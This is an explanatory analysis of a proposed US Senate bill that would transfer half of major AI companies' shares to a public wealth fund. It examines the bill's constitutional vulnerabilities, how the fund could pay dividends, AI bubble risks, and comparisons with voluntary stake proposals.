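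The professors also suggest defending the transfer as a special assessment, a charge on landowners who benefit from a public project such as the drainage of a swamp. Courts uphold these charges unless they are flagrantly arbitrary, a threshold the professors say is easy to meet. But the government would have to show that it had improved AI companies' property much as a drainage district improves land, and the bill relies on the contribution of writers and artists, not of the government.

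### Is it a direct tax?

Even if the courts accepted that the transfer is a tax, Congress might have imposed it in the wrong way. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Moore v. United States* (2024) describes two classes of federal tax. Indirect taxes fall on activities or transactions and must follow the same rules throughout the country. Direct taxes fall on people or property, and Congress must apportion them so that each state's share of the tax matches its share of the population.

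No apportioned version of this tax could work, because each state would have to supply a share of the total equal to its share of the population. Suppose covered companies are worth $10 trillion and the tax has to raise $5 trillion. Two states with 10 percent of the population each would then owe $500 billion apiece. If one has AI companies worth $6 trillion and the other has AI companies worth $100 billion, the tax rate would be about 8 percent in the first and 500 percent in the second. A state with no AI companies could not pay at all. Congress seems not to have passed an apportioned tax since the Civil War.

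The drafters tried to avoid this by calling the levy an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity". An excise is an indirect tax, and precedent gives the label some support. In *Flint v. Stone Tracy Co.* (1911), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on corporations' income as an excise on doing business in corporate form. From 1917 to 1926, Congress taxed corporations for doing business, based on the value of their capital stock, which is close to what Sanders proposes. But that tax was at most $1 per $1,000 of value, and a 50 percent tax is 500 times that rate.

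The transfer is also hard to defend as a tax on activity because the bill uses AI activity only to determine whether a company owes shares, then bases the number on its equity. Two companies with the same equity would give up the same number of shares even if one had $201 million in AI sales and the other had $20 billion. Bearer-Friend and Polcz themselves write in a footnote that their tax could count as an excise but that "in economic effect it is likely to be viewed as a property tax". A company's lawyers would surely quote that footnote, especially since the U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Moore* that property taxes "remain direct taxes".

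The additional tax on later issues of stock is much more likely to survive a challenge. Issuing shares is a transaction, and the Supreme Court upheld a federal tax on sales of stock in 1904. A court could therefore strike down the initial transfer as a direct tax and uphold the tax on new shares. The government would then get a much smaller stake, and only as companies issued new stock.

*Moore* doesn't settle whether the initial transfer is a direct tax. Charles and Kathleen Moore invested $40,000 in an Indian company that made profits for years without paying them a dividend. Under a 2017 law, they owed $14,729 in tax on their share of those profits. They argued that this was a tax on their stock. The Court upheld it as an income tax because the company had earned the income, even though the Moores had not received it.

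That reasoning doesn't apply to the Sanders bill, which would tax companies that have never earned a profit. The Sixteenth Amendment exempts income taxes from apportionment, so it wouldn't exempt this tax. The majority in *Moore* also stated in a footnote that its analysis did not address "taxes on holdings, wealth, or net worth". The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Declines to Decide Whether Sixteenth Amendment Requires “Realization”* lists these among the taxes whose constitutionality the ruling left undecided.

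Opponents of wealth taxes still find *Moore* encouraging. According to the Heritage Foundation's *After Moore v. U.S., Wealth Taxes Are Only Mostly Dead*, Justice Kavanaugh avoided the question but filled his opinion with statements that would undermine such taxes. That seems right about how some justices would vote, but statements not needed to decide a case do not bind later courts.

Supporters of a narrower apportionment rule cite a 1796 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a federal tax on carriages, which are property, without apportionment. Justice Samuel Chase wrote that he was inclined to think only two taxes were direct, a tax on each person and a tax on land, though he added that this was not a judicial opinion. The Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank, writes that the line between direct and indirect taxes remains very uncertain more than two centuries later.

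Glogower makes the fullest case for reading the apportionment requirement narrowly. Apportionment entered the Constitution during a bargain over how many House seats Southern states would get for the people they enslaved, and the framers left the term "direct tax" vague. For about a century, the Supreme Court avoided applying the requirement to new taxes in ways that would severely limit Congress. Then, in 1895, it struck down an income tax in *Pollock v. Farmers' Loan & Trust Co.* The Sixteenth Amendment reversed that result, but Glogower argues that judges and politicians still treat apportionment as a major barrier, which benefits rich people who own a lot of stock.

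The history is persuasive, and the Sanders tax would clearly be indirect under Chase's view. But the Court has moved away from that view. In the 2012 health insurance case, Chief Justice Roberts noted that the Court had continued to treat taxes on personal property as direct. The bill wouldn't easily pass Glogower's own replacement for the apportionment rule either. That test would depend on who pays a tax, on what basis, and how severe the burden is, and few federal taxes have been as severe as a one-time charge of half a company.

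The direct-tax argument is less certain than the takings argument because the sponsors have precedents for an excise measured by stock, but it also limits how they can fix the takings problem. A $5 billion cash tax on a $10 billion company would look more like an ordinary tax than a demand for shares does, but also more like a tax on net worth.

### A tax bill that began in the Senate

S. 4825 began in the Senate, but the Constitution's Origination Clause requires revenue bills to begin in the House. The Senate may amend such bills.

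The sponsors could argue that S. 4825 isn't a revenue bill in the constitutional sense. In *United States v. Munoz-Flores* (1990), the Supreme Court considered a charge on convicted criminals that mostly went into a fund for crime victims. It held that a law raising money for a particular program, rather than for government in general, may begin in either chamber. The Sanders tax would also go into a separate fund, but that fund could pay for health care, education, housing or checks to everyone, which covers a large part of what governments do.

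The argument could also weaken the sponsors' defense against the takings claim, which requires them to present the transfer as a genuine tax for the general welfare. To answer the Origination Clause challenge, they would have to present it mainly as a program for governing AI companies. A law can be both, as a federal appeals court decided in 2014 when it rejected an Origination Clause challenge to the health insurance mandate. Still, a judge who heard that the government mostly wanted control would be more inclined to agree with Somin.

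The House would probably act before any court did. It routinely uses a resolution known as a blue slip to return Senate bills that it thinks intrude on its power over revenue. The sponsors could avoid the objection by having a House member introduce the same text. The Senate could also take an unrelated tax bill that the House had passed and replace its contents. It did so with the Affordable Care Act, which began as a House bill about tax credits for service members buying homes. In *Flint*, the Supreme Court upheld a corporate tax that the Senate had added to a House tariff bill. The objection could defeat S. 4825, but not a 50 percent tax that Congress passed in a bill that originated in the House.

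### Who could sue, and when?

The CRS report mentions shareholders as possible challengers, but the litigation over AIG, an insurer the government rescued in the 2008 financial crisis, suggests they would have trouble.

In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion and demanded almost 80 percent of the company in return. Starr International, a large shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive, sued for tens of billions of dollars. In 2015 a judge on the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Federal Reserve had no legal authority to demand the stock. But Starr received nothing, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless.

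Two years later a federal appeals court overturned even that partial victory, holding that Starr had no right to bring the claim. The dilution had hurt all shareholders in proportion to their holdings, so the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had decided not to sue. The Sanders tax would dilute all shareholders in the same way. They might do better by suing over their right to vote on new stock, which the bill overrides, but the claim for the lost value would probably belong to the company.

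The rest of the AIG case helps the companies. AIG's board agreed to the deal and the company received an enormous loan, but a company covered by the bill would get nothing for its shares and could not refuse. The government also could not argue that the shares were worthless anyway, since companies such as Nvidia are thriving without a rescue.

A company's directors would have to sue quickly, because once the Fund had its shares, it could elect directors who might drop the lawsuit. Courts sometimes let shareholders sue on a company's behalf if the people in charge have a conflict of interest, and in 1999 an appeals court applied that principle to a company controlled by a federal agency. Private shareholders would have a good argument for the same treatment.

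Suing before handing over the shares would be harder. The Anti-Injunction Act bars anyone from suing to stop the collection of a federal tax. Taxpayers usually pay and then sue for a refund, as the Moores did. They can challenge some taxes in the Tax Court before paying, but the bill does not add its tax to those.

The Anti-Injunction Act could prevent companies from blocking the levy in advance, even if the levy is really a taking. In 1922, the Supreme Court refused to let a company block a federal tax on companies that employed children. On the same day, it ruled for another company that had paid the tax and sued for a refund, holding that the tax was really a penalty and unconstitutional. The Court does allow an injunction if the government has no chance of winning and the taxpayer would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. But the government can argue that it has a chance as long as the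 law on taxes paid in stock is unsettled.

The Hornes refused to hand over their raisins and challenged the fine without paying it first. Echeverria and Blumm explain that this worked only because of an unusual agricultural law. Normally an owner has to let the taking happen and then sue for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims. An AI company that copied the Hornes would also risk the bill's penalty for underpayment, which could give the government 60 percent or more of its shares.

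If a company won, a court would have to choose between returning the shares and ordering the government to pay for them. If the government paid the company, full compensation would be twice what the private owners lost, because the Fund would own half of the payment. Suppose the $10 billion company has issued enough new shares to give the Fund half ownership, costing private owners $5 billion. A $5 billion payment would raise the company's value to $15 billion, but the private owners' half would be worth $7.5 billion, still $2.5 billion less than before. To compensate them fully, the government would have to pay $10 billion, as if it had bought the new shares at the old market price. Sanders expects the Fund to hold about $7 trillion, so by the same arithmetic full compensation would be about $14 trillion, more than two years of federal revenue.

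Congress clearly doesn't intend to pay that. In *Eastern Enterprises*, the four justices who found a taking were willing to block the law instead of sending the company to another court for compensation. A judge would probably prefer to cancel the Fund's shares for similar reasons, although tax refunds normally come in money and the bill gives no procedure for returning stock. A refund case could take several years, during which the Fund could vote its shares. A court that later canceled them could not easily reinstate a chief executive the Fund had removed or revive a merger it had blocked.

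## Could the Fund pay what is promised, and what if AI shares fall?

The Congressional Research Service report does not estimate what the bill would raise or cost, and Su leaves out the sums that Sanders advertises. There seems to be no official estimate either. Once a full committee approves a bill, the Congressional Budget Office normally estimates its cost using revenue figures from the Joint Committee on Taxation, but no committee has approved S. 4825.

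The figures in the news therefore come from Sanders. He expects the Fund to start with $7 trillion of stock and pay out 5 percent a year, or $350 billion. Divided among about 340 million people, that is $1,029 each. The arithmetic is right, but the payments would drop below $1,000 if the Fund were worth less than $6.8 trillion, and the Associated Press reported his estimate as "nearly $7 trillion".

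Cash is a bigger problem, because much of the $7 trillion would be stock in companies that pay small dividends or none. The Fund could hardly pay $1,000 a person without selling shares, which the bill may not allow. Regular sales would also gradually reduce the public's share of the votes below half.

### Where the $7 trillion comes from

If a 50% stake in the covered companies is worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth $14 trillion in total. NPR reported that Sanders' staff calculated the size of the checks, but neither his office's press release nor the U.S. Senate summary of the bill lists the companies included in the $7 trillion. His office described its method only as "current valuations".

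Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders’ New AI Bill Would Pay Americans $1,000 a Year* traces the figure to the valuations of the country's "top AI labs", but the labs alone are worth far too little to support it. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in June, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz put OpenAI's planned stock market listing at about $1 trillion. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was worth more than $2 trillion, according to the economist Dean Baker of CEPR, a progressive think tank. A half share of all three companies would be worth about $2 trillion and would pay each American less than $300 a year.

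Nvidia must be in the total too. Baker gives its peak value as $6 trillion, which brings the sum to about $10 trillion. The combined value of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta is several times the missing $4 trillion, so Sanders' staff probably counted only some of these companies, or only part of each.

Counting part of each would match the bill, since the public would get half of only the AI businesses. But nobody knows what Amazon's AI business would be worth as a separate company, because it has never had its own traded shares. Some value could also be counted twice. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic, so their share prices already include part of Anthropic's value.

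If the tax itself lowered the companies' valuations by 20 percent, the Fund would start with $5.6 trillion and the yearly payment would be about $820.

### How the bill sets the payout

Under the Senate text, the 5 percent limit depends on the Fund's average month-end value during the same fiscal year. Nobody could calculate the exact limit until the year ended, but Congress is supposed to pass its spending laws before the year begins.

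A one-year average also gives little protection from a crash. Alaska bases its yearly withdrawal on its fund's average value over five earlier years, so a fall in the market reduces spending gradually. Suppose the Sanders Fund held $7 trillion for six months and $3.5 trillion for the next six. Its average would be $5.25 trillion, and Congress could spend about $262 billion, or 7.5 percent of what was left. If the Fund stayed at $3.5 trillion for another year, the limit would fall to $175 billion, or about $515 a person.

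Five percent is fairly high for a permanent fund. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* notes that Norway limits yearly spending from its fund to 3 percent. Stocks have historically returned more than 5 percent a year after inflation, so the rate is not reckless for a fund with shares in many industries, but it is riskier for a fund that depends on one industry.

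The Fund would also have trouble spreading its risk. The bill places it among the trust funds in the tax code, which already requires the Treasury to invest those funds' idle cash in US government bonds. The Commission could perhaps argue that its power to manage the Fund overrides that rule. Otherwise, it could exchange AI shares for government bonds but not for shares in banks, farms or foreign companies, which Norway's fund can buy.

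Even a full payout might not reach anyone as a check, because Congress could spend it all on social programs. Alaska pays its residents dividends from a state fund, and the bill's findings list them as $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Part of that variation is political. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, explains that Alaska's fund now helps pay for the state budget, so dividends compete with schools and roads. A Congress with a large deficit would also be tempted to use dividend money for the budget.

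### Can the Fund sell its shares?

Axios reports that the bill prohibits the Fund from selling any of its stock, and asks how the Fund could pay out 5 percent a year without doing so. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz write that the shares "could be regularly sold off" to raise revenue.

The dispute comes from one badly drafted sentence, which says that no distribution or appropriation from the Fund "shall require the sale or other disposition" of its shares. The heading, "Preservation of equity interests", supports Axios's reading. But the sentence limits only what a payout may require, and it does not forbid the Commission from selling shares for other reasons.

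Two other parts of the bill suggest that it does not completely ban selling the shares. One gives the Fund "any income or gain" from its shares, and an owner usually realizes a gain by selling. The other pays the Commission's running costs from the Fund's "assets and income", which suggests that the Commission can turn assets into cash.

The remaining question is whether shares can be sold to pay for checks. Suppose the Fund has $35 billion in cash and Congress appropriates $350 billion. The Treasury could make the payment only if someone sold shares, so the appropriation would seem to "require" a sale, which the rule forbids. But if the Commission had already chosen to sell $315 billion of stock, the Fund would have the cash and the appropriation would not require a sale.

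This is probably the best reading. Under it, Congress could spend only the cash in the Fund, so the seven commissioners would control how large the checks could be by deciding whether to sell shares. Commissioners who cared more about the shares' voting power than about raising money could refuse to sell. Congress could then pass a law ordering a sale, since one Congress can't stop a later one from changing the law.

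The sentence may have come from the professors' earlier proposal. According to *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks*, from Windfall Trust's newsletter on the economics of AI, their law article favored a fund that would not trade its shares but could borrow against them. The bill gives the Fund no power to borrow, so the drafters seem to have kept only the part about not trading.

### What the Fund could pay without selling

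If the Fund's shares paid annual dividends of 0.5 percent, it would receive $35 billion a year, or about $100 a person. This assumed rate may be too high. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, notes that AI companies do not typically pay dividends. He is a tax law professor at the University of Michigan who supports public control of AI companies, which makes his doubts about the money somewhat more credible.

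To pay the other $315 billion, the Fund would have to sell 4.5 percent of its shares every year. Investors trade tens of billions of dollars of Nvidia stock on a typical day, so the market could probably absorb the listed shares. But the public's stake would fall from 50 percent to about 48 percent after one year and 32 percent after ten.

| After ten years | Sell shares to pay the full 5% | Pay out dividends only |
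|---|---|---|
| Public stake | 32% | 50% |
| Yearly payment per person if share prices stay flat | $650 | $100 |
| Yearly payment per person if share prices rise 10% a year | $1,680 | $270 |

These figures assume a constant population and no new share issues. Bearer-Friend and Polcz write that such a large Fund could sell shares regularly without losing influence over companies. That might be true for a year or two, since many small investors don't vote, but it is not true for a decade of sales at the rate Sanders' checks require.

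Avi-Yonah goes further and warns that there may eventually be no revenue left. A fund that sells a fixed percentage of its shares never runs out completely, and if prices rise quickly, its payments can grow even as its stake shrinks. But he is right that the government would be selling off its ownership. Sanders promises both a permanent half of the votes and $1,000 a year, and the Fund could deliver both only if AI companies started paying very large dividends.

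The Fund's directors could push for those dividends. But a company pays the same dividend on every share of a class, so private owners would receive as much as the Fund. To give the Fund $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, which is more than the nearly $600 billion Su cites as projected US investment in AI for 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had not made a profit when Sanders announced the bill, so they would have to borrow or cut spending to pay dividends.

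The Fund could keep its votes for a while by borrowing against its shares. If Congress allowed it to borrow $315 billion a year at 4 percent interest, it would owe about $3.8 trillion after ten years. Interest would then be about $150 billion a year, more than four times the $35 billion in dividends. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also mention derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. For example, the Fund could charge investors for the right to buy its shares later at a fixed price. If prices rose, the Fund would miss some of the gains and might have to hand over the shares.

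### Payments based on estimated values

The payout limit depends on what the Fund's shares are worth, which is hard to know for companies not on a stock market.

The Treasury could value a start-up from the price of a recent share sale, but this can be very misleading. Suppose an investor pays $1 billion for 1 percent of a start-up. At that price the company is worth $100 billion and the Fund's half is worth $50 billion, so Congress could spend $2.5 billion more a year. But the company has paid the Fund nothing, and nobody has offered to buy $50 billion of its stock. The investor may also have bought preferred shares, which are worth more than the ordinary shares that make up much of the company.

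The Treasury would only have to revalue unlisted shares once a year, so their official price could stay high for months after listed AI stocks had crashed. The Treasury secretary, who serves the president, would also have a political reason to choose high valuations before an election. Raising the estimated value of $1 trillion of unlisted shares by 10 percent would allow another $5 billion of spending.

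This problem has shrunk for the AI labs since June because Anthropic has sold shares to the public. It could still be very large for the AI businesses that Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have to split off.

### What savers would lose

Axios asks whether the tax would take money from the average Americans it is meant to help, because pension funds and 401(k) retirement accounts own much of the stock. Su doesn't discuss this, but she reports that the eight large technology companies she lists make up more than 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies.

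A saver with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the index therefore has more than $40,000 in those eight companies. If the tax covered all of their business, the saver would lose more than $20,000. The loss on these eight would be smaller than that, because their non-AI businesses would be exempt and Apple might not be covered at all.

But each American's share of a $7 trillion Fund would be about $20,600. The tax would cost someone more than that only if they owned more than $41,000 of covered stock. Most Americans own much less, and a family of four would have four shares in the Fund. Foreign investors would also bear some of the loss. Bearer-Friend and Polcz are right that the tax would mainly burden people who can afford it.

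But the comparison assumes that the Fund pays out in full. At $1,029 a year, a saver who lost $20,000 would recover it in about 20 years, and a 75-year-old might not live that long. If the Fund paid only dividends, at $100 a year, recovery would take 200 years. The saver would also take the loss immediately, while Congress would have to vote on every payment.

The tax usually wouldn't change what a retired teacher with a traditional fixed pension receives, but it would leave the pension fund with less money to pay pensions. State and local taxpayers would have to make up much of the difference.

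Reason argues that the AI boom already benefits most Americans, citing an 11 percent rise in the average 401(k) balance at Fidelity in the year to March 2026. That figure includes workers' own contributions and gains on other stocks, and it leaves out everyone without an account. It is better evidence that savers could lose money if AI shares fall than that most Americans are benefiting from the boom.

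### Is AI investment a bubble?

Su gives much more space to the risk of a crash than to the bill. She cites the $420 billion that large US technology companies spent on AI infrastructure in 2025, the $1 trillion expected worldwide in 2026, and a forecast of $7.5 trillion in additional AI spending from 2026 through 2030. The $7.5 trillion is roughly the combined yearly output of Japan and France, and more than Sanders expects the whole Fund to be worth.

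She also notes that in August US stock prices were historically high compared with company profits. Baker puts them at close to 40 times yearly earnings, more than twice the long-term average and near the peak of the dot-com boom. Nvidia's market value reached almost 20 percent of US economic output, compared with a peak of about 6 percent for Microsoft in the 1990s.

Su's chart of past booms comes from *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is based in Switzerland and owned by central banks. The chart covers booms from the American canals of the 1830s and British railways of the 1840s to the dot-com years. The paper's views are not necessarily those of the BIS.

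The paper models AI as a race in which a few winners take most of the revenue. If two rivals each spend another $10 billion on computers and neither improves its chance of winning, much of the $20 billion is wasted. Each company still has to spend the money, because it would fall behind if only its rival did.

The model then adds debt and circular deals, in which companies invest in their own customers. If revenue is lower than expected, indebted firms have to sell equipment that has few uses outside AI. Because they all sell at once, prices collapse and the losses grow. The researchers set the model's values using company accounts and published deals, and traced how one firm's failure could spread to others.

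By one model's estimate, companies are investing about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society, or around three times as much if lower prices attract few extra customers. At the lower ratio, about $280 billion of the $420 billion spent in 2025 would have been worthwhile. In the model, larger booms end in deeper busts, and borrowing to invest early makes a bust more likely.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that AI is a race with few winners. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, instead ask what investors would have to believe for similar spending to make sense. They calculate that a successful boom would have to make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive, and write that the largest technology firms risk bankruptcy if profits don't grow to match their spending.

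Revenue figures since then are encouraging for the companies. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026. Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, a BIS economist who worked on the race paper, accepts that demand for AI is "clearly vast" and could justify a lot of new computing power, according to PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*. But many investors in British railways lost money even though the railways were useful.

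AI firms raised $243 billion from bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023, according to Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) in *AI and the global economy*. Prospect, a British magazine, gives Nvidia's $100 billion investment deal with OpenAI as an example of circular finance, since OpenAI was to spend the money on Nvidia's chips. The Fund would own half of each company, so if OpenAI could no longer pay for chips, the public would lose on both holdings.

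### Who would bear the losses?

Sanders responds to the risk of a crash by saying that the government would pay nothing for its shares. "We're not buying it. We're getting it", he told reporters, according to *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (Munis, 2026). His office went further, writing that if the companies lost value, they "would bear the losses, not the federal government".

The first statement is mostly right. The Treasury would not have paid for its shares, so it could not lose a purchase price, and shareholders are generally not responsible for a company's debts. If every covered company failed, the government's shares would be worthless, but it would not owe the companies' lenders anything.

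The Fund would bear half of any fall in a company's value, because it would own half of the company. If a company worth $10 billion fell to $4 billion, the Fund and the private owners would each lose $3 billion. The Nasdaq, an index with many technology stocks, fell almost 80 percent in the dot-com crash between 2000 and 2002. A similar fall would reduce a $7 trillion Fund to about $1.4 trillion and the yearly payment to about $200.

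The government could wait for prices to recover instead of selling. Avi-Yonah points out that a government that never sells avoids having to accept a loss but also never collects the gain. Sanders's Fund couldn't wait out a crash while selling shares every year to pay for checks. Once Congress had used the money for housing or health care, a crash would force it to cut those programs, raise taxes or borrow. The crash might also come during a recession, when other tax revenue was falling and more people needed help.

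The transfer would also cost the Treasury some tax revenue. Private owners pay tax on their gains, and the transfer would reduce those gains. A founder whose stake fell from $1 billion to $500 million would owe up to $119 million less in federal tax when selling it. Companies might also deduct the value of the shares they hand over. Congress barred such a deduction for its 2022 tax on stock buybacks, but this bill does not. The IRS might still refuse the deduction, but if it didn't, a company that paid $5 billion in stock could save up to $1.05 billion in corporate income tax.

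The bill sensibly forbids using the Fund to rescue a failing company, but it doesn't stop Congress from using other money. If the government owned half the company and voters expected checks from that stake, it would have more reason to pay for a rescue than it does now. Avi-Yonah adds that voters might blame the government, as part owner, if AI caused serious harm.

### Would the Fund protect people who lose their jobs?

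One good argument for public ownership doesn't depend on AI shares always rising. If AI replaced many workers, wages would fall while the companies selling AI might become much more profitable. A fund that held shares in those companies would gain money just when workers needed it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that investors' high valuations already reflect an expected shift of income from workers to shareholders.

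The shift had barely begun by the summer. Su writes that as of July 2026 there was no evidence that AI had widely disrupted the labor market. A study published that month by Aldasoro and colleagues also found little displacement, but some early signs of weakness. In the two years to the third quarter of 2025, employment grew about 0.8 percentage points less in the US sectors most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. Unemployment rose by an average of 0.75 percentage points in countries well prepared for AI and stayed flat in the others.

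Neither comparison proves that AI was the cause, because exposed sectors and countries differ from others in many other ways. Windfall Trust describes a similar dispute about junior workers. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied hundreds of millions of hires and job advertisements in four countries and found that remote work explained the drop in junior hiring much better than exposure to AI did. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger replied that companies using AI hired fewer juniors even for jobs that nobody can do from home. Remote work and AI probably both contributed to the drop.

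The Fund would be imperfect insurance even if the job losses came. Su describes a scenario where unemployed workers spend less and fall behind on their loans, hurting other businesses and then banks. AI shares could fall along with everything else. Windfall Trust also notes that the profits might go to businesses that use AI instead of those that develop it, or customers might get most of the benefit through lower prices. The Fund would own chipmakers and data centers as well as AI labs, but not the insurers or law firms that saved money by replacing staff.

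The Fund's payments would also be small compared with a lost salary. A $1,029 check would replace about 2 percent of a $60,000 salary, and people who still had jobs would get the same amount. The bill allows Congress to direct the whole $350 billion to people out of work instead, which would give them $35,000 each if ten million qualified. But Sanders has promoted equal checks for everyone.

### The effect on new investment

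Su warns that concentrated investment in AI, by governments or others, could divert money from the rest of the economy in the near term. This objection applies more to the government buying AI shares than to the Sanders bill, which would put no public money into the companies. The evidence is also mixed. Aldasoro and colleagues found that total investment was higher in countries well prepared for AI, which suggests AI spending had not displaced housing or public works. Their comparison doesn't rule out that it displaced investment by other businesses.

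The bill could instead drive private investors away from AI, but the extent would depend on how a company pays for its projects. Suppose a $10 billion data center would add $12 billion to a covered company's value. If the company uses its own cash, its private owners bear half the cost, $5 billion, and get half the value, $6 billion. They gain $1 billion, so they would still want to build it.

If the company sells new stock to pay for the data center, the Fund gets a free share for each one sold. Private shareholders get half of the added value, or $6 billion, but the new investors receive $10 billion of stock, so the existing private owners would lose $4 billion. They would gain only if the data center added more than $20 billion in value. This rule encourages extra borrowing, and the BIS paper finds that debt makes losses in a bust worse.

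Start-ups would suffer more than large companies. An investor might put $100 million into a new company for a one in ten chance of a stake worth $1.5 billion, which is an average return of $150 million. If success means handing over half the stake, the average return falls to $75 million and the investor is better off keeping the money. Windfall Trust adds that a government that takes shares once might do it again, so investors could leave even if Congress promised to stop at 50 percent.

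Some reduction in spending would be good if the BIS paper is right about the race, but the bill would discourage the wrong spending. The paper is mainly about rivals spending heavily on computing power. The largest of them can pay for much of it from their own profits, and the tax would barely discourage that spending. It would do more to discourage small companies with new ideas, because they usually have to sell stock to raise money.

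The Fund's votes might do more to slow the race than the tax would. An owner of half of each of two rival companies gains little when one takes customers from the other, so the Commission would have a financial reason to oppose spending that only shifted market share between them. But the bill's ban on coordinating competitors could prevent the Commission from opposing such spending at more than one company.

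## How does the bill compare with other ways for the public to own part of AI?

The bill would compel companies to take part, whereas companies agreed to nearly all the other arrangements in the Congressional Research Service report. The government usually gave something in return, such as cash, a loan or an export license. The AI companies' own proposals and the White House talks also concern voluntary stakes, though nobody has settled the details.

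### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

Su lists wealth funds "funded by equity stakes in AI firms" among the possible ways to share AI's gains. Of the two companies, only OpenAI has called for such a fund, but a reader could conclude that both want one because Su describes their policy papers together.

OpenAI released its paper "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age" on 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The paper's Public Wealth Fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people with no investments, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The fund would pay its proceeds directly to citizens. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also suggests higher capital gains taxes on top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings.

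OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) is vague about where the fund would get its assets. According to a line quoted by Futurism, policymakers and AI companies should "work together to determine how to best seed the fund". That could mean a gift, a purchase or a tax, but since OpenAI expects to help design the plan, it is not asking Congress to take half its shares. On the paper's web page, OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

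In June, Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework with three tiers of response, depending on how high unemployment rises. The first tier, for unemployment of about 5 percent, includes investment accounts for every American. These would build on Trump Accounts, which Congress created for children in 2025. Anthropic would extend them to young adults and to workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, then to all adults of working age. People could withdraw money to retrain or move for work.

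Anthropic suggests funding the accounts partly "with equity in AI companies", without specifying whether companies would donate the shares, sell them or owe them as a tax. Each account would belong to one person, so Congress could not spend the money on something else as easily as it could with the Sanders Fund. But Anthropic doesn't propose that the government use the shares to vote or elect directors. It also concedes that the accounts would grow slowly and would not protect people who lose their jobs soon.

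A wealth fund appears only in Anthropic's third tier, which covers unemployment above any historical peak. Other options in that tier include universal basic income and partial worker ownership of AI companies, but Anthropic writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that situation. An earlier Anthropic list of ideas also included wealth funds, with a warning that the list did not necessarily represent the company's positions.

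Neither company supports a compulsory transfer of shares. Both mention new taxes, and Anthropic writes that it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share". But a tax paid in cash would leave the companies' current owners in control. Both companies also have an interest in a milder plan than Sanders'.

### The White House talks

On 5 June 2026, four days after Sanders announced his bill, President Trump told reporters that he wanted Americans to be partners "in this revolution". Fortune (2026) reported that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Trump also said he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on some economic questions, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). The main difference was that Trump was discussing stakes companies would give voluntarily.

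Trump's cabinet had not agreed on where the shares would go. Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them in Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. Bessent's plan would give the money to children, and Lutnick's would let a future government decide who benefits. Schena writes that Vice President JD Vance also indicated in June that the White House would support owning AI stock.

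OpenAI first pitched a government stake in 2025, but Semafor called the idea an "extremely tough sell" to almost everyone else in the industry. Harvey (2026) reported in *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* that Microsoft and Meta had shown little interest. By mid-June, Trump had still not held the meeting he had promised with chief executives.

The only specific figure came on 2 July, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company. Tom's Hardware calculated that the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. That is a one-time sum of about $125 for each American. If a fund instead paid out 5 percent of the stake's value each year, as the Sanders bill allows, each person would get about $6 a year.

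The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI would donate the shares, so the government would not have to pay for them. Sam Altman wanted other AI companies to give similar stakes, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) cites a person familiar with the talks who called them very preliminary.

OpenAI's motives are open to question. At the time of the offer, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to win favor with the administration. In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Rebecca Patterson says she thinks OpenAI can easily raise money, while Sebastian Mallaby argues that the company is in financial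 trouble and hopes a government stake will reassure investors before it sells shares to the public. On either view, OpenAI might get benefits worth more than $42.6 billion from its gift.

No agreement between the White House and an AI developer appears to have become public by early December 2026.

### Intel: a stake with few votes

The largest federal stake that Su lists is in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government got 9.9 percent of the company for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the deal in *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* as in effect a conversion of Intel's grant under the CHIPS and Science Act. That 2022 law subsidizes American chip factories.

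Intel consented to the government's stake, although it gave up the shares for money it had expected to receive as a subsidy. The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. An ordinary investor with a 9.9 percent stake would be freer to oppose the managers.

The deal has gone extremely well financially. Axios reported that Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 percent by July 2026, which would make an $8.9 billion stake worth roughly $44 billion. Chip stocks in general had also risen, but Mallaby points out that Intel far outperformed a chip-stock index.

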